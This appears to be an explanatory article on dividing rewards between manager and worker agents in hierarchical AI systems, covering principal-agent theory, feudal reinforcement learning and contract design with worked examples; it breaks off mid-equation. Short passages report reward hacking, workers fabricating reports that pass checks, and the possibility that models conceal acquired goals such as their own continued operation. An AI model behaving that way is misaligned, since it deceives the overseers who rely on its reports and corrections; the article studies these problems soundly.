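# Splitting rewards between a manager and its workers when their objectives differ

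## Managers, workers and the rewards that pass between them

Many AI systems divide a task between a manager, which sets subtasks, and workers, which carry them out. The designer has to decide how to reward each level, which becomes hard when the levels have different objectives. Economists have studied the same problem between employers and employees since the 1970s under the name principal-agent theory. Machine-learning researchers face it when they use rewards to train a hierarchy of programs.

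Suppose a language model must identify a novelist from three clues: she trained as a doctor, won a certain prize, and died in the town where she was born. The model acts as manager and sends out three copies of itself as workers. One searches the list of prize winners, another searches registers of physicians, and the third searches local obituaries. Each works in its own session and sends back a short report. The manager compares the reports and answers with one name, which a grader marks right or wrong.

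Suppose the obituary worker reports the wrong woman, but the manager overrules it and gives the right name. Should that worker share in the reward? Or suppose the manager gives the wrong name because it trusted the obituary report over two good ones. Should the other two workers be penalized? The reward may also need to account for the manager's decision to send out three workers, when a single search for doctors who won the prize might have been enough.

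These questions arise in working systems such as Anthropic's Research feature, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2025. Its lead agent plans the research and creates parallel agents to do the searching. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a system of this sort and points out that a successful run can contain misleading reports, while a failed run can contain useful ones. If the trainer gives every worker the final mark, training strengthens the bad obituary report in the case where the manager overruled it, and weakens two good reports in the other case. One way to avoid this is to train only the lead agent. *PARSER* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, does this with a reward that depends on whether the lead agent's answer exactly matches the correct one. The subagents stay frozen, so the designers do not have to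 decide what the workers deserve, but the workers cannot improve. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out a separate problem with the manager's choices. A reward for what an agent does after it delegates does not measure whether delegating was a good idea, so the paper's method gives each act of delegation its own reward.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the program to make high rewards more likely. The reward does not indicate what the program should have done instead. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where someone supplies the right answer for each example.

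The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the program is in some *state* s and chooses an *action* a. Its rule for choosing is its *policy*, often written π. The environment then returns a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action (this is what "Markov" means). The aim, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

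V(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the program scores slightly higher by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

For the worker searching the obituaries, the state is its brief and everything it has read so far. Its actions are search queries and, at the end, the report. The policy is the language model. The reward is zero at every step until the run ends, so learning is slow because the worker gets only one number for dozens of decisions. Working out which decisions contributed to that reward is called *credit assignment*, and it is harder in a team because several parties make the decisions.

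A manager fits the same model one level up. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a hierarchy for text-based environments in which a manager looks at the current state and the final goal and proposes the next subgoal, and an "employee" picks the actions that should reach it. The manager's actions are the subgoals it proposes. Its training raises the rate at which the pair reaches the final goal, and takes place in a simulator that contains the already trained employee and checks whether the employee can reach the proposed subgoal within a set number of steps. The worker is therefore part of the manager's environment, and any change in the worker's behavior changes the results of the manager's choices. The workers also depend on the manager because, as Wu and colleagues note, its briefs determine which tasks they get to learn from.

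### The manager as principal

*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) gives a general definition of the agency relation, in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. (Here the principal is called the manager and the agent the worker, since "agent" already has a meaning in AI.) The manager sets a fee in advance, and the worker then chooses the act that is best for itself given that fee. Ross observed that the theory would lose much of its interest if the fee could depend on the act itself, because the manager could then set a fee that forces the act it prefers. The difficulty arises when the fee can depend only on the result.

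Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this *hidden action*; the older name, from insurance, is moral hazard. It arises only when the manager cannot observe what the worker does and the worker's action influences the result without fully determining it. If the action fully determined the result, the manager could infer the action from the result. Arrow distinguished hidden action from *hidden information*, where the manager may see what the worker does but doesn't know enough to tell whether it was the right thing to do. A patient usually faces both problems with a doctor.

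A result can reveal little about how hard a worker tried. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a gold mine, where a miner who works hard makes a large find with probability 2/3 and one who shirks makes it with probability 1/3. Suppose the owner initially thinks hard work and shirking are equally likely. After a small find, the owner should put the chance of shirking at 2/3. If the owner dismisses every miner with a small find, a third of those dismissed will have worked hard.

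Hidden action causes harm only when interests conflict. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), published when Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the economics prize for contract theory, describes the problem as requiring both a conflict of interests and actions that nobody can measure perfectly. An employee who always acted in both parties' interest could have a fixed salary.

A team of language models fits the principal-agent problem closely enough that *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage subagents, defines its task as one. The manager works with text alone, so it has to pass images and sound to subagents that can process them, and only the final combined answer counts towards the score. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervising model cannot see what its subagents do. First, each subagent has its own context window (the limited stretch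 of text a model can take in at once), so the supervisor cannot see what a subagent has read unless the subagent reports it. Second, a subagent's behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody can readily interpret. Third, its reasoning often stays internal or reaches the supervisor as an explanation written afterwards.

A software manager could read its workers' logs, but it would then lose much of the benefit of delegating. Wu and colleagues deliberately keep the workers' long search records out of the manager's context, so that it has room for the whole question. This is done for efficiency, and the records are hidden only while the system runs. During training, the engineers can open the logs, and they have a separate judging model read each report alongside the search results behind it. Employers seldom have a comparable way to check their workers' reports.

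In a firm, the person who assigns the work often sets the pay too, whereas in a team of language models the manager usually writes the briefs and an engineer sets the rewards. A worker model under the engineer's control also cannot turn the job down, so the *participation constraint*, the economists' condition that the worker be no worse off for accepting, does not apply. It does apply when the worker belongs to somebody else. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base their case for contracts on that situation, in which different organisations host the AI agents and no single designer controls their training.

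### Three ways to split a reward

The arrangements that researchers have tried differ in a great many details, but nearly all of them are variants or mixtures of three.

The manager can set a goal g and give the worker a new reward that depends on reaching it. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the state equals g and 0 otherwise. The prize-list worker would earn its reward for a complete list of winners with medical training, regardless of the final answer. The worker is then not penalized for others' mistakes, but its reward also doesn't depend on whether the list was useful, so the manager has to choose good goals. Feudal reinforcement learning is the oldest line of work on this arrangement.

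**A team reward, copied or divided.** The grader's mark is the only reward, and a rule determines how much of it each worker receives. The mark can be copied, so that each of the three workers receives all of it, or divided into shares, which may have to add up to the whole. Money has to be divided because a firm cannot pay its entire revenue to every employee, but a training reward is a number, which an engineer can copy to a thousand workers. Some of the results economists have proved about teams depend on the shares adding up to the whole, a requirement called *budget balance*, so one has to check in each case whether they apply to a trained system.

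**A manager can add a payment to the reward a worker already has.** Ivanov and colleagues write the worker's reward as r(s, a) + b(o). The worker gets r(s, a) from its own action, and this is typically negative to represent effort. The manager pays b(o) when outcome o occurs and keeps r^p(o) − b(o), its own reward from the outcome minus the payment (its reward may also depend on the state). The rule b is called a *contract*. Payments cannot be negative, and they depend on the outcome because the manager does not see the action. If the obituary worker belonged to another company, and each search cost that company money, the manager might offer a fee for every report that passed a check.

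The last of these is the only one in which the manager gives something up. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually rewrites the agents' rewards at will. Ivanov and colleagues object that this practice assumes a freedom to intervene that nobody has over other people's software, and that it ignores the cost of intervening. Neither objection has much force inside a single laboratory, where an engineer who owns all the models can overwrite r(s, a) and doesn't need to offer payments that outweigh it.

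### Where the aims come apart

Suppose the obituary worker stops after two searches and sends in a thin report. At least three different faults could lie behind it.

The worker may have costs or aims of its own. For Arrow the typical case is effort, which is unpleasant for the worker and valuable to the manager. For a program the cost may be computing time that its owner pays for. The worker can also have a reason to do too much work. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that providers now mostly charge for AI agents by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word). A provider that charges by the token earns more from a longer search, whether or not the search finds anything. Rauba and colleagues add a more troubling possibility, that language models acquire goals during training that nobody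 gave them, such as their own continued operation, and conceal them.

Even when the worker has no contrary aim, the reward may poorly measure what the manager wants. If the reward counts reports delivered, a report based on two searches earns as much as one based on twenty. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing program that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This is called *reward hacking*. A larger reward makes the problem worse because the program pursues the wrong quantity harder.

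The remaining possibility is that the worker did what the manager intended, but the manager's aim differs from that of the people it serves. For example, the manager's training may have favoured quick answers, so it asked for a quick look when the user would have been happy to wait an hour. Ross remarked in passing that the manager of a firm is essentially an agent of the shareholders. Every manager in the middle of a chain is in the same position, and if its aim is wrong, more obedient workers will carry out its mistake more faithfully.

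These problems need different remedies. A higher fee may make searching worth the effort, but it won't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. If the instructions are wrong, neither a higher fee nor a better measure will help.

In the system of Wu and colleagues, the manager and the workers are the same network under different instructions, and the only team reward is for a correct final answer. Neither has a private interest for a contract to overcome. The split of the reward still matters because, unlike in the economists' account, the rewards partly shape the workers themselves. If training rewards the misleading obituary report, the next version of the worker will write more like it.

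A reward can be a payment to someone who wants it, or a signal used to change a system during training. An employee reads the contract, wants the money and decides how hard to work. A model in training may never observe its reward; the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights afterwards. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a program rewarded for putting trash in a bin will most likely come to pursue that goal rather than the reward itself, though he allows that some systems might value the reward. The payment b(o) of Ivanov and colleagues is both a payment and a training signal. The worker's policy takes the contract as an input before it acts, as an employee would, and the learning algorithm uses the payment to change the policy.

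## Subgoal rewards for a worker trained to obey its manager

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton modeled subgoal rewards on the medieval fief because it is an extreme case of control. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it and rewards or punishes them as it chooses, and the manager above controls it in the same way. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

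Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a worker for reaching its assigned subgoal, even if the subgoal was a mistake and doesn't help with the manager's own task. The worker gets nothing if it misses the subgoal, even if its actions happened to bring about what the manager wanted. In the search for the novelist, the worker sent for the prize list would earn nothing if it came back with the novelist's name but not the list.

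This helps most early in training, when the system almost never completes the whole task. A worker rewarded only for the final answer would receive zero reward on almost every attempt. With reward hiding, the lower levels can become quite competent before the system has ever reached the top-level goal.

*Information hiding* means that each level sees the world only in the detail it needs to make its own choices. A worker does not know what task its manager received, and the manager's superior does not know how the manager carried it out. A manager still has to know when a task counts as done and roughly how much effort it took. The rule is meant to reduce the number of situations each level has to learn about.

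Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They repeatedly divided the maze into quarters, with a manager for every region at each level. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or a search within the current one. Managers at every level learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how well each action turns out in each state. The state included the order from above, so the best move from a square could depend on the order.

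A manager revised its estimate of an order's value only if the levels below had carried the order out. If it ordered a move south and the agent moved east instead, the outcome didn't show whether south was a good order. Dayan and Hinton called this learning only from the "honest labour" of sub-managers.

The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong places, but it then learned to reach the goal much faster. When the experimenters moved the goal, the system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old place, and then quick, because the lower levels already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning parameters and advised care in reading the curves.

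They also described drawbacks. Each worker has to learn to satisfy every order it might receive, including useless ones, which is wasteful unless the task is likely to change. At one square near the barrier, the trained system went north when south was better because of how the maze was divided into regions. Their main concern was that the upper levels distinguish only coarse regions, but the agent's next moves can depend on details inside those regions, which can make a problem impossible for the hierarchy to solve.

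### FeUdal Networks

The designers of the maze drew the regions themselves, which is hard to do for a video game. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), a neural network finds its own subgoals. Its manager module turns the screen image into a state vector s_t and outputs a goal vector g_t of length 1, which gives the direction the state should move over the next c steps (c was 10 in the experiments). The worker module chooses a game action at every step. It can follow a direction more reliably than it can reach an exact destination, and the same direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, is useful from many starting points.

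The worker's reward for obedience is

r_t^I = (1/c) Σ_{i=1..c} cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For each of the last c goals, the formula takes the cosine between the direction the manager asked for and the direction the state has moved since the manager set that goal. The worker's reward is the average of these cosines and does not include the game score. With c = 2 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7.

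The manager learns from the game score alone, through the update

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ)), where A_t = R_t − V_t

Here θ stands for the network's weights, R_t for the discounted score that followed and V_t for the manager's earlier estimate of that score. If play went better than expected, A_t is positive and the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved; if play went worse, it turns the goal away from that direction. The manager can therefore learn which directions lead to higher scores without examining the worker's individual actions. The derivation assumes that the state's movements cluster around the direction the manager sets, and the worker's reward encourages the worker to move the state that way.

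Vezhnevets and colleagues argued that training the whole network on one signal, by passing corrections from the worker's actions back into the manager, would make the manager's goals lose their meaning and become just internal variables. A version trained this way performed much worse.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" gives up strict reward hiding by training the worker on the game's reward as well as on obedience. The worker maximises R_t + αR_t^I, where R_t is the discounted sum of game rewards, R_t^I is the discounted sum of obedience rewards, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on obedience. A purely feudal version, with the worker trained on obedience alone, beat the alternative ways of training the manager but fell short of the full system. A plausible reason is that the manager's direction leaves many choices open, and the game score can guide the worker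 in making them. High values of α went with high scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but the best value could be lower in other games.

The best-known result is on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer must get past lethal traps to a key before scoring any points. A network of similar size without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million training steps to reach 400 points, the score for clearing the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. The feudal network cleared the room in under 200 million steps and went on to score up to 2,600. Two of its subgoals, the ladder and the key, roughly matched ones that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. But the network without a hierarchy did better on Alien, and on Seaquest and Breakout, where rewards come quickly and long-range planning matters less.

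### Managers and workers as separate agents

The manager and worker in that system are two parts of one player. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, made them separate learned agents and gave one manager several workers acting at once. In their main test, a "speaker" that cannot move sees which coloured landmark each "listener" should go to. The listeners can move but do not know their targets. The usual approach gives everyone a team reward that decreases as the listeners get farther from the correct landmarks. Ahilan and Dayan kept this reward for the speaker, which acted as manager, but rewarded each listener for being close to the landmark the speaker had assigned, even if it was the wrong one.

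They compared the result with two methods that use the team reward. DDPG trains each agent on its own observations, and MADDPG adds a component that receives every agent's observations and actions during training. The table gives the mean reward per episode, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is the score for going to the middle of the landmarks.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
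|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

On the easiest version, the hierarchy had no advantage, and MADDPG learned in fewer than half as many episodes. With ten listeners, both team-reward methods did worse than simply going to the middle. A listener trained on a team reward has to learn what the speaker's messages mean while the speaker is still changing how it uses them. In the feudal version, each message has a fixed meaning because the designers decided in advance which landmark it would reward. Some of the advantage must come from this predefined code, since the other methods had to learn their own. Ahilan and Dayan limit their claim to cases where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

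Two adjustments to the training also mattered. The workers trained first, while an untrained manager gave them more or less random orders, because a manager that learns alongside unskilled workers may discard good subgoals that the workers cannot reach yet. The manager also had to repeat each order for eight steps of a 25-step episode. Without the repetition, performance dropped to about the level of MADDPG.

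In a second task, three workers had to cover three targets among six landmarks without bumping into each other. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and the other methods had over four times as many collisions. In the feudal team, only the workers involved in a collision were penalized for it, whereas in the comparison methods all the agents shared the penalty. The feudal workers were therefore trained on collision penalties as well as the manager's reward.

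### What obedience can cost

A worker can perfectly obey a sensible command and still make the whole task go worse. Suppose a manager orders a worker to leave a room, and each step gives a reward of −1. The near door is 3 steps away and leaves another 10 steps to the goal. The far door is 5 steps away and leaves only 4. A worker rewarded for leaving quickly takes the near door, so the journey takes 13 steps instead of 9. More training will not help, because the worker already does its own task optimally.

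*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) names the two standards involved. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks beneath it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. The 13-step journey is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. The 9-step journey is hierarchically optimal, since the order to leave the room allowed the worker to use the far door.

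Dietterich's remedy is to add the value of the worker's final location to the worker's reward. If the near door has a value of −10 and the far door has a value of −4, the near route is worth −3 − 10 = −13 and the far route is worth −5 − 4 = −9, so the worker takes the far door. But knowing these values amounts to having solved the rest of the task. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. It has to solve the whole problem again after each revision, so it may be no faster than learning without a hierarchy.

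In practice he left the values to the programmer, usually 0 for the intended endings and a fixed penalty such as −100 for all others. The programmer can easily get these wrong. If the task for the second room counts leaving the room as a success, a worker there will often go straight back through the door, and the system will shuttle between the two rooms forever.

There are good reasons to accept recursive optimality anyway. A worker that has learned to leave a room without regard to what comes next can reuse that skill in any task that includes the room. *Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation* (2021) accepts that a robot's combined route may be longer than necessary, because training on short stretches needs less data and carries over to new layouts. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that hierarchical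 agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience, though a badly matched set of subtasks can slow learning too. Dayan and Hinton's original algorithm does not guarantee even this weaker form of optimality, since, as Dietterich noted, it does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy.

### When people can judge only short pieces

Subgoals can also make a task easier for people to supervise. Yan and Lipton, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), consider a model that writes long essays for readers who can reliably rate only short texts. A high-level policy chooses the arguments and a low-level policy writes each one out. An essay with H_h arguments of H_l words each has H_h × H_l words, but readers can rate only texts no longer than the larger of H_h and H_l. With 10 arguments of 200 words each, they can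 rate a 200-word passage but not the full 2,000-word essay.

While writing a passage, the low-level policy receives

r(s, a) + κ · 1[this is the last step and the state is the goal]

The first term is the reader's score for the writing, between 0 and 1 per word. The second is a bonus for making the argument that the high-level policy assigned. Yan and Lipton set κ to at least 2H_hH_l, which is 4,000 in this example, or higher if needed for the best policy to reach the goal every time. With κ this large, an eloquent passage that misses its argument cannot outscore a clumsy one that makes it. The next passage then starts where the high-level policy planned, so errors in one passage do not disrupt the plan for the rest.

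When readers give numerical scores, scores for short passages are enough. Yan and Lipton prove that the essay's total shortfall from the best achievable is bounded by a sum of the passages' shortfalls, so errors add rather than multiply. With a standard learning algorithm for the passages, the average shortfall over K essays shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

Many language models learn instead from comparisons, where people only indicate which of two texts is better. Comparing passages is not always enough. A reader who compares two versions of an argument about cost can tell which is better written, but not whether the essay should have argued from fairness. To judge that, someone has to compare whole outlines.

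The reader of an outline could imagine each argument as the model would currently write it, or as a perfect writer would. Imagining perfect writing is easier, but it biases the reader's judgment because the model will not write perfectly. With N_l passage comparisons and N_h outline comparisons, the error falls as N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) if readers judge by the model's current ability, and as N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) if they imagine perfect writing. Halving the error from passages takes four times as many passage comparisons in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second.

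These theorems assume that every subgoal is reachable, and they compare the result with the best essay that the available subgoals permit. If the designer has several schemes for choosing subgoals, an algorithm that tries them all and gradually favours the most successful can do nearly as well as the best of them, but no better.

### Rewarding workers with the manager's advantage

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid designing a reward for each subgoal by computing the workers' rewards from the manager's own results. They use the *advantage function* A(o, g), which measures how much better than average things go when a manager who observes o sends goal g. In their three-level system a sub-manager sends a worker a goal that stays in force for α steps (unrelated to the α above), and at each of these steps the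 worker receives

r^w = A(o, g)/α

If the sub-manager normally expects a return of 6 but expects 8 after sending this goal, the advantage is 2. With α = 5, the worker receives 0.4 per step. Sub-managers receive a share of the top manager's advantage in the same way, plus the reward the worker collected from the environment. Marzi and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2019) with the earlier single-agent version.

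This breaks reward hiding. A worker can earn a negative reward after carrying out a bad order, or a positive one after ignoring its order and finding something valuable by chance. Training therefore pushes it to make its manager's decisions turn out well, which is not the same as obeying them. In principle this also solves the problem of the two doors, because an advantage accounts for the return that comes after the worker leaves the room.

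Marzi and colleagues prove that a worker that maximises this reward also maximises the return on the overall task. The proof requires the other levels to stay fixed while the worker learns, the discount factor to be close to 1, and α to be fairly small. In their experiments, they break the first condition by training all levels together, relying on earlier evidence that this does no harm.

In one experiment, ten agents gathered resources on a grid. An agent could consume a resource for its own reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which made the episode last longer. On the hardest version, the three comparison methods learned only to maximise individual reward, while the hierarchy still achieved high returns. In another task, also giving the workers the environment's reward did not improve performance, although Vezhnevets and colleagues had found that their worker needed it. This is probably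 because an advantage already contains information about the overall task, whereas a cosine between two directions does not.

### Workers with their own aims, doubtful completion and bad commands

Dayan and Hinton's design works as intended if the worker has no aims or costs of its own, if the manager can tell whether its command was met, and if its commands are good. Later systems relax each of these conditions.

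Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, give the workers private preferences and skills that the manager has to discover. The manager offers worker i a goal g_i and a bonus b_i for reaching it. A worker that reaches goal g receives

u_g + b_i · 1[g = g_i]

where u_g is how much it likes that goal anyway. The manager earns v_g − b_i when a worker reaches its assigned goal, with v_g the goal's worth to the manager. In one of their environments a worker values its favourite resource at 1 and all others at 0, and the manager earns 3 for each resource collected under a contract. A bonus of 1 leaves the worker indifferent between the assigned resource and its favourite. A bonus of 2 wins it over and leaves the manager a gain of 1.

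The workers choose goals by how much they want them, regardless of their skills, so they may accept contracts they cannot fulfil. The manager therefore records how often each worker has finished each goal at each bonus. After training, it could manage new workers. However, most workers in these experiments followed fixed rules, so the results do not show what happens when the workers are also learning. If workers can also hide how hard they try, the manager needs the contracts that economists designed for that problem.

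In a maze, a program can check whether the worker reached the right region. It is much harder to check an order such as "find a reliable source for her medical training". In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model writes subgoals in ordinary English, and the user of the system has to supply a test that returns 1 if the subgoal is done and 0 if not. If workers earned their reward by passing this test, its errors would invite reward hacking. The method instead keeps the environment's reward and adds a bonus

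F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where Φ is the language model's score for how promising a state is for the subgoal g, and s′ is the state after s. The worker gains when the score rises and loses when it falls, so it cannot collect bonuses by going round in circles. The paper proves that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, which means that poor scores may slow the learning down but do not change what counts as success. *SCOPE* deals with a related problem, commands that the worker cannot carry out, by testing them in simulation first.

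A manager can give the wrong command or change commands at the wrong time. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) illustrates the timing problem inside a reasoning network, where it reuses the cosine reward of Vezhnevets and colleagues as a training penalty. If the manager issues a new direction at every step, the worker's movements never build up, but if it holds one direction for eight steps, the worker can overshoot.

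*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model that acts as both manager and worker. At every turn the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal, such as "heat the object", or write a new one, and then it acts. It gets no reward for reaching the subgoal. The choice to keep or switch, the subgoal and the action all receive credit from the return on the whole task, so a badly chosen subgoal can lose credit even if the model carries it out. The paper builds on an existing system, HiPER. On more than half of all turns, HiPER replaced a subgoal it had held for only one turn, so its subgoals did little to coordinate a series of actions.

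The remedy is a small penalty on the keep-or-switch decision when the model drops a subgoal before about two turns or holds it for more than about eight. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The better of two methods without a hierarchy reached 59.1% on ALFWorld and 51.3% on WebShop. A different model with about a billion parameters improved from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the 95% interval for the first gain runs from 0.2 to 16 points. The limits are guesses based on the length of these tasks, and the penalties depend on how long a subgoal has lasted, not on whether the model has achieved it.

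## Contracts for one worker whose effort is hidden

A bonus for reaching a subgoal is a simple contract. The bonus needed depends on the worker's cost of effort and on how often the worker would reach the subgoal without trying. Economists calculate it with a model from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) and *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983).

### The hidden-action model

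The manager first announces a contract b. The worker then chooses an action a, which costs it c(a) and leads to outcome o with probability p(o | a). The outcome is worth r(o) to the manager, and the manager pays the worker b(o). Both sides know the possible actions, their costs and the probabilities, so the manager can predict the worker's choice under any contract even though it cannot observe the action.

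The worker's expected gain is its expected payment minus the action's cost, c(a), and the manager's is the expected worth of the outcome minus the expected payment. The payment cancels when the two gains are added, so their joint gain is the expected worth of the outcome minus c(a). The *first best* is the action with the largest joint gain. A manager that could see and order actions would choose it.

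A contract meant to induce action a must satisfy the participation constraint and two other conditions. *Incentive compatibility* means that no other action would leave the worker better off. *Limited liability* means that no payment is negative. If the worker has an action that costs nothing, these two conditions imply the participation constraint, because the worker can always take that action and receive at least zero.

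The cheapest contract for action a then solves a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly:

minimise Σ_o p(o | a) b(o)

subject to Σ_o p(o | a) b(o) − c(a) ≥ Σ_o p(o | a′) b(o) − c(a′) for every other action a′, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every o

The manager solves one program for each action and picks the action that leaves it the most after payment. The usual convention is that a worker indifferent between two actions takes the one the manager prefers. Each program is linear because both sides care only about average payoffs. Grossman and Hart showed that the program is convex instead if the worker dislikes risk and its utility splits into separate parts for pay and effort.

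The program has no solution for some actions. Dütting and colleagues explain in their survey that no contract can get the worker to choose an action if a mixture of other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. For example, if fabricating reports takes less effort than researching them, and fabricated reports pass every check as often as researched ones, no fee based on those checks will motivate the worker to do the research.

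### A bonus worked through

Suppose the obituary worker belongs to another company, and a correct report is worth 10 to the manager. If the worker idles and sends back the first name it finds, it spends nothing and is right with probability 0.2. If it searches thoroughly, it spends 3 and is right with probability 0.8. The manager eventually learns whether the report was right, but not how the worker produced it.

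Let the manager pay b for a correct report and f for a wrong one. The worker prefers the thorough search if

0.8b + 0.2f − 3 ≥ 0.2b + 0.8f

which simplifies to b − f ≥ 5. Only the gap between the payments affects the worker's choice, so the manager sets f to zero, the lowest payment allowed, and b to 5. The expected payment is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The thorough search yields 8 on average, so the manager keeps 4. If it offered nothing, the worker would idle and the manager would keep 2.

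The worker receives 4 on average for work that costs it 3. The extra 1 is its *agency rent*. The worker could collect the same amount by idling under this contract (0.2 × 5 = 1), so the manager has to match it to make effort attractive. If the manager could see the searches, it would pay 3 and keep 5.

The rent also changes what the manager is willing to buy. The table repeats the calculation for less valuable reports.

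| Worth of a correct report | Joint gain, thorough search | Joint gain, idling | Manager keeps, thorough search | Manager keeps, idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The thorough search raises the chance of a correct report by 0.6, so it is worth its cost of 3 when a correct report is worth more than 5. But the manager has to pay 4 in expectation to get the search, so the manager gains from it only when a correct report is worth more than 6.67. Between these two values, for example at 6, the manager does better by letting the worker idle, even though the search is worth its cost.

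With success probabilities p₁ for effort and p₀ for idling, the smallest bonus that induces effort is c/(p₁ − p₀), and the rent is p₀ times that bonus. If idling never succeeded, the bonus would be 3.75 and the rent zero. If idling succeeded with probability 0.6, the bonus would be 15 and the rent 9. The rent therefore arises because an idle worker can succeed by luck, and the manager can reduce it by tying the bonus to a test that idle workers seldom pass.

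### Selling the project to the worker

The manager could avoid the rent by selling the worker the right to the report's value. For example, the worker could pay 5 in advance and receive the full 10 if the report is correct. A thorough search then gives the worker 8 − 3 − 5 = 0 on average, and idling gives it 2 − 5 = −3. The worker therefore searches thoroughly, and the manager keeps the 5 whether or not the report is correct. If a correct report is worth 6, a price of 1.8 has the same effect.

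This arrangement achieves the first best without monitoring. Holmström (2016) describes it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, as renting the technology to the worker. Harris and Raviv (1979) concluded that a manager therefore gains nothing by monitoring a worker who is *risk neutral*, meaning one who cares only about average pay.

But a thorough worker is still wrong one time in five, and it then loses its 5 on top of the cost of the search. Limited liability forbids such a loss. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) points out that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. Even a worker with enough money may dislike the risk and insist on a lower price. Hidden action therefore does damage only when the worker also has limited liability or dislikes risk.

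### Insurance against incentives

A *risk-averse* worker prefers a certain payment of 4 to a gamble that averages 4. If the manager is risk neutral, the cheapest way to employ such a worker is a fixed wage, which puts all the risk on the manager. But a fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try. Any contract that rewards results exposes the worker to luck, and the manager has to compensate the worker for that risk.

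Holmström illustrated the trade-off with a repairman whose effort a sets the average time before a machine breaks down. The repairman's utility is 2√w − a², where w is his payment. In Holmström's numerical example, if the manager can see the effort, the best contract pays a fixed wage of 1/4 for an effort of 1. If the manager cannot see it, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² for a machine that runs for time x, and the effort drops to 1/2. The repairman then earns 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 1/2, and more if it lasts longer. A weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 12/16 to 9/16 when the effort is hidden.

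When the worker chooses between low and high effort, the best contract that secures high effort satisfies

1/u′(b(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

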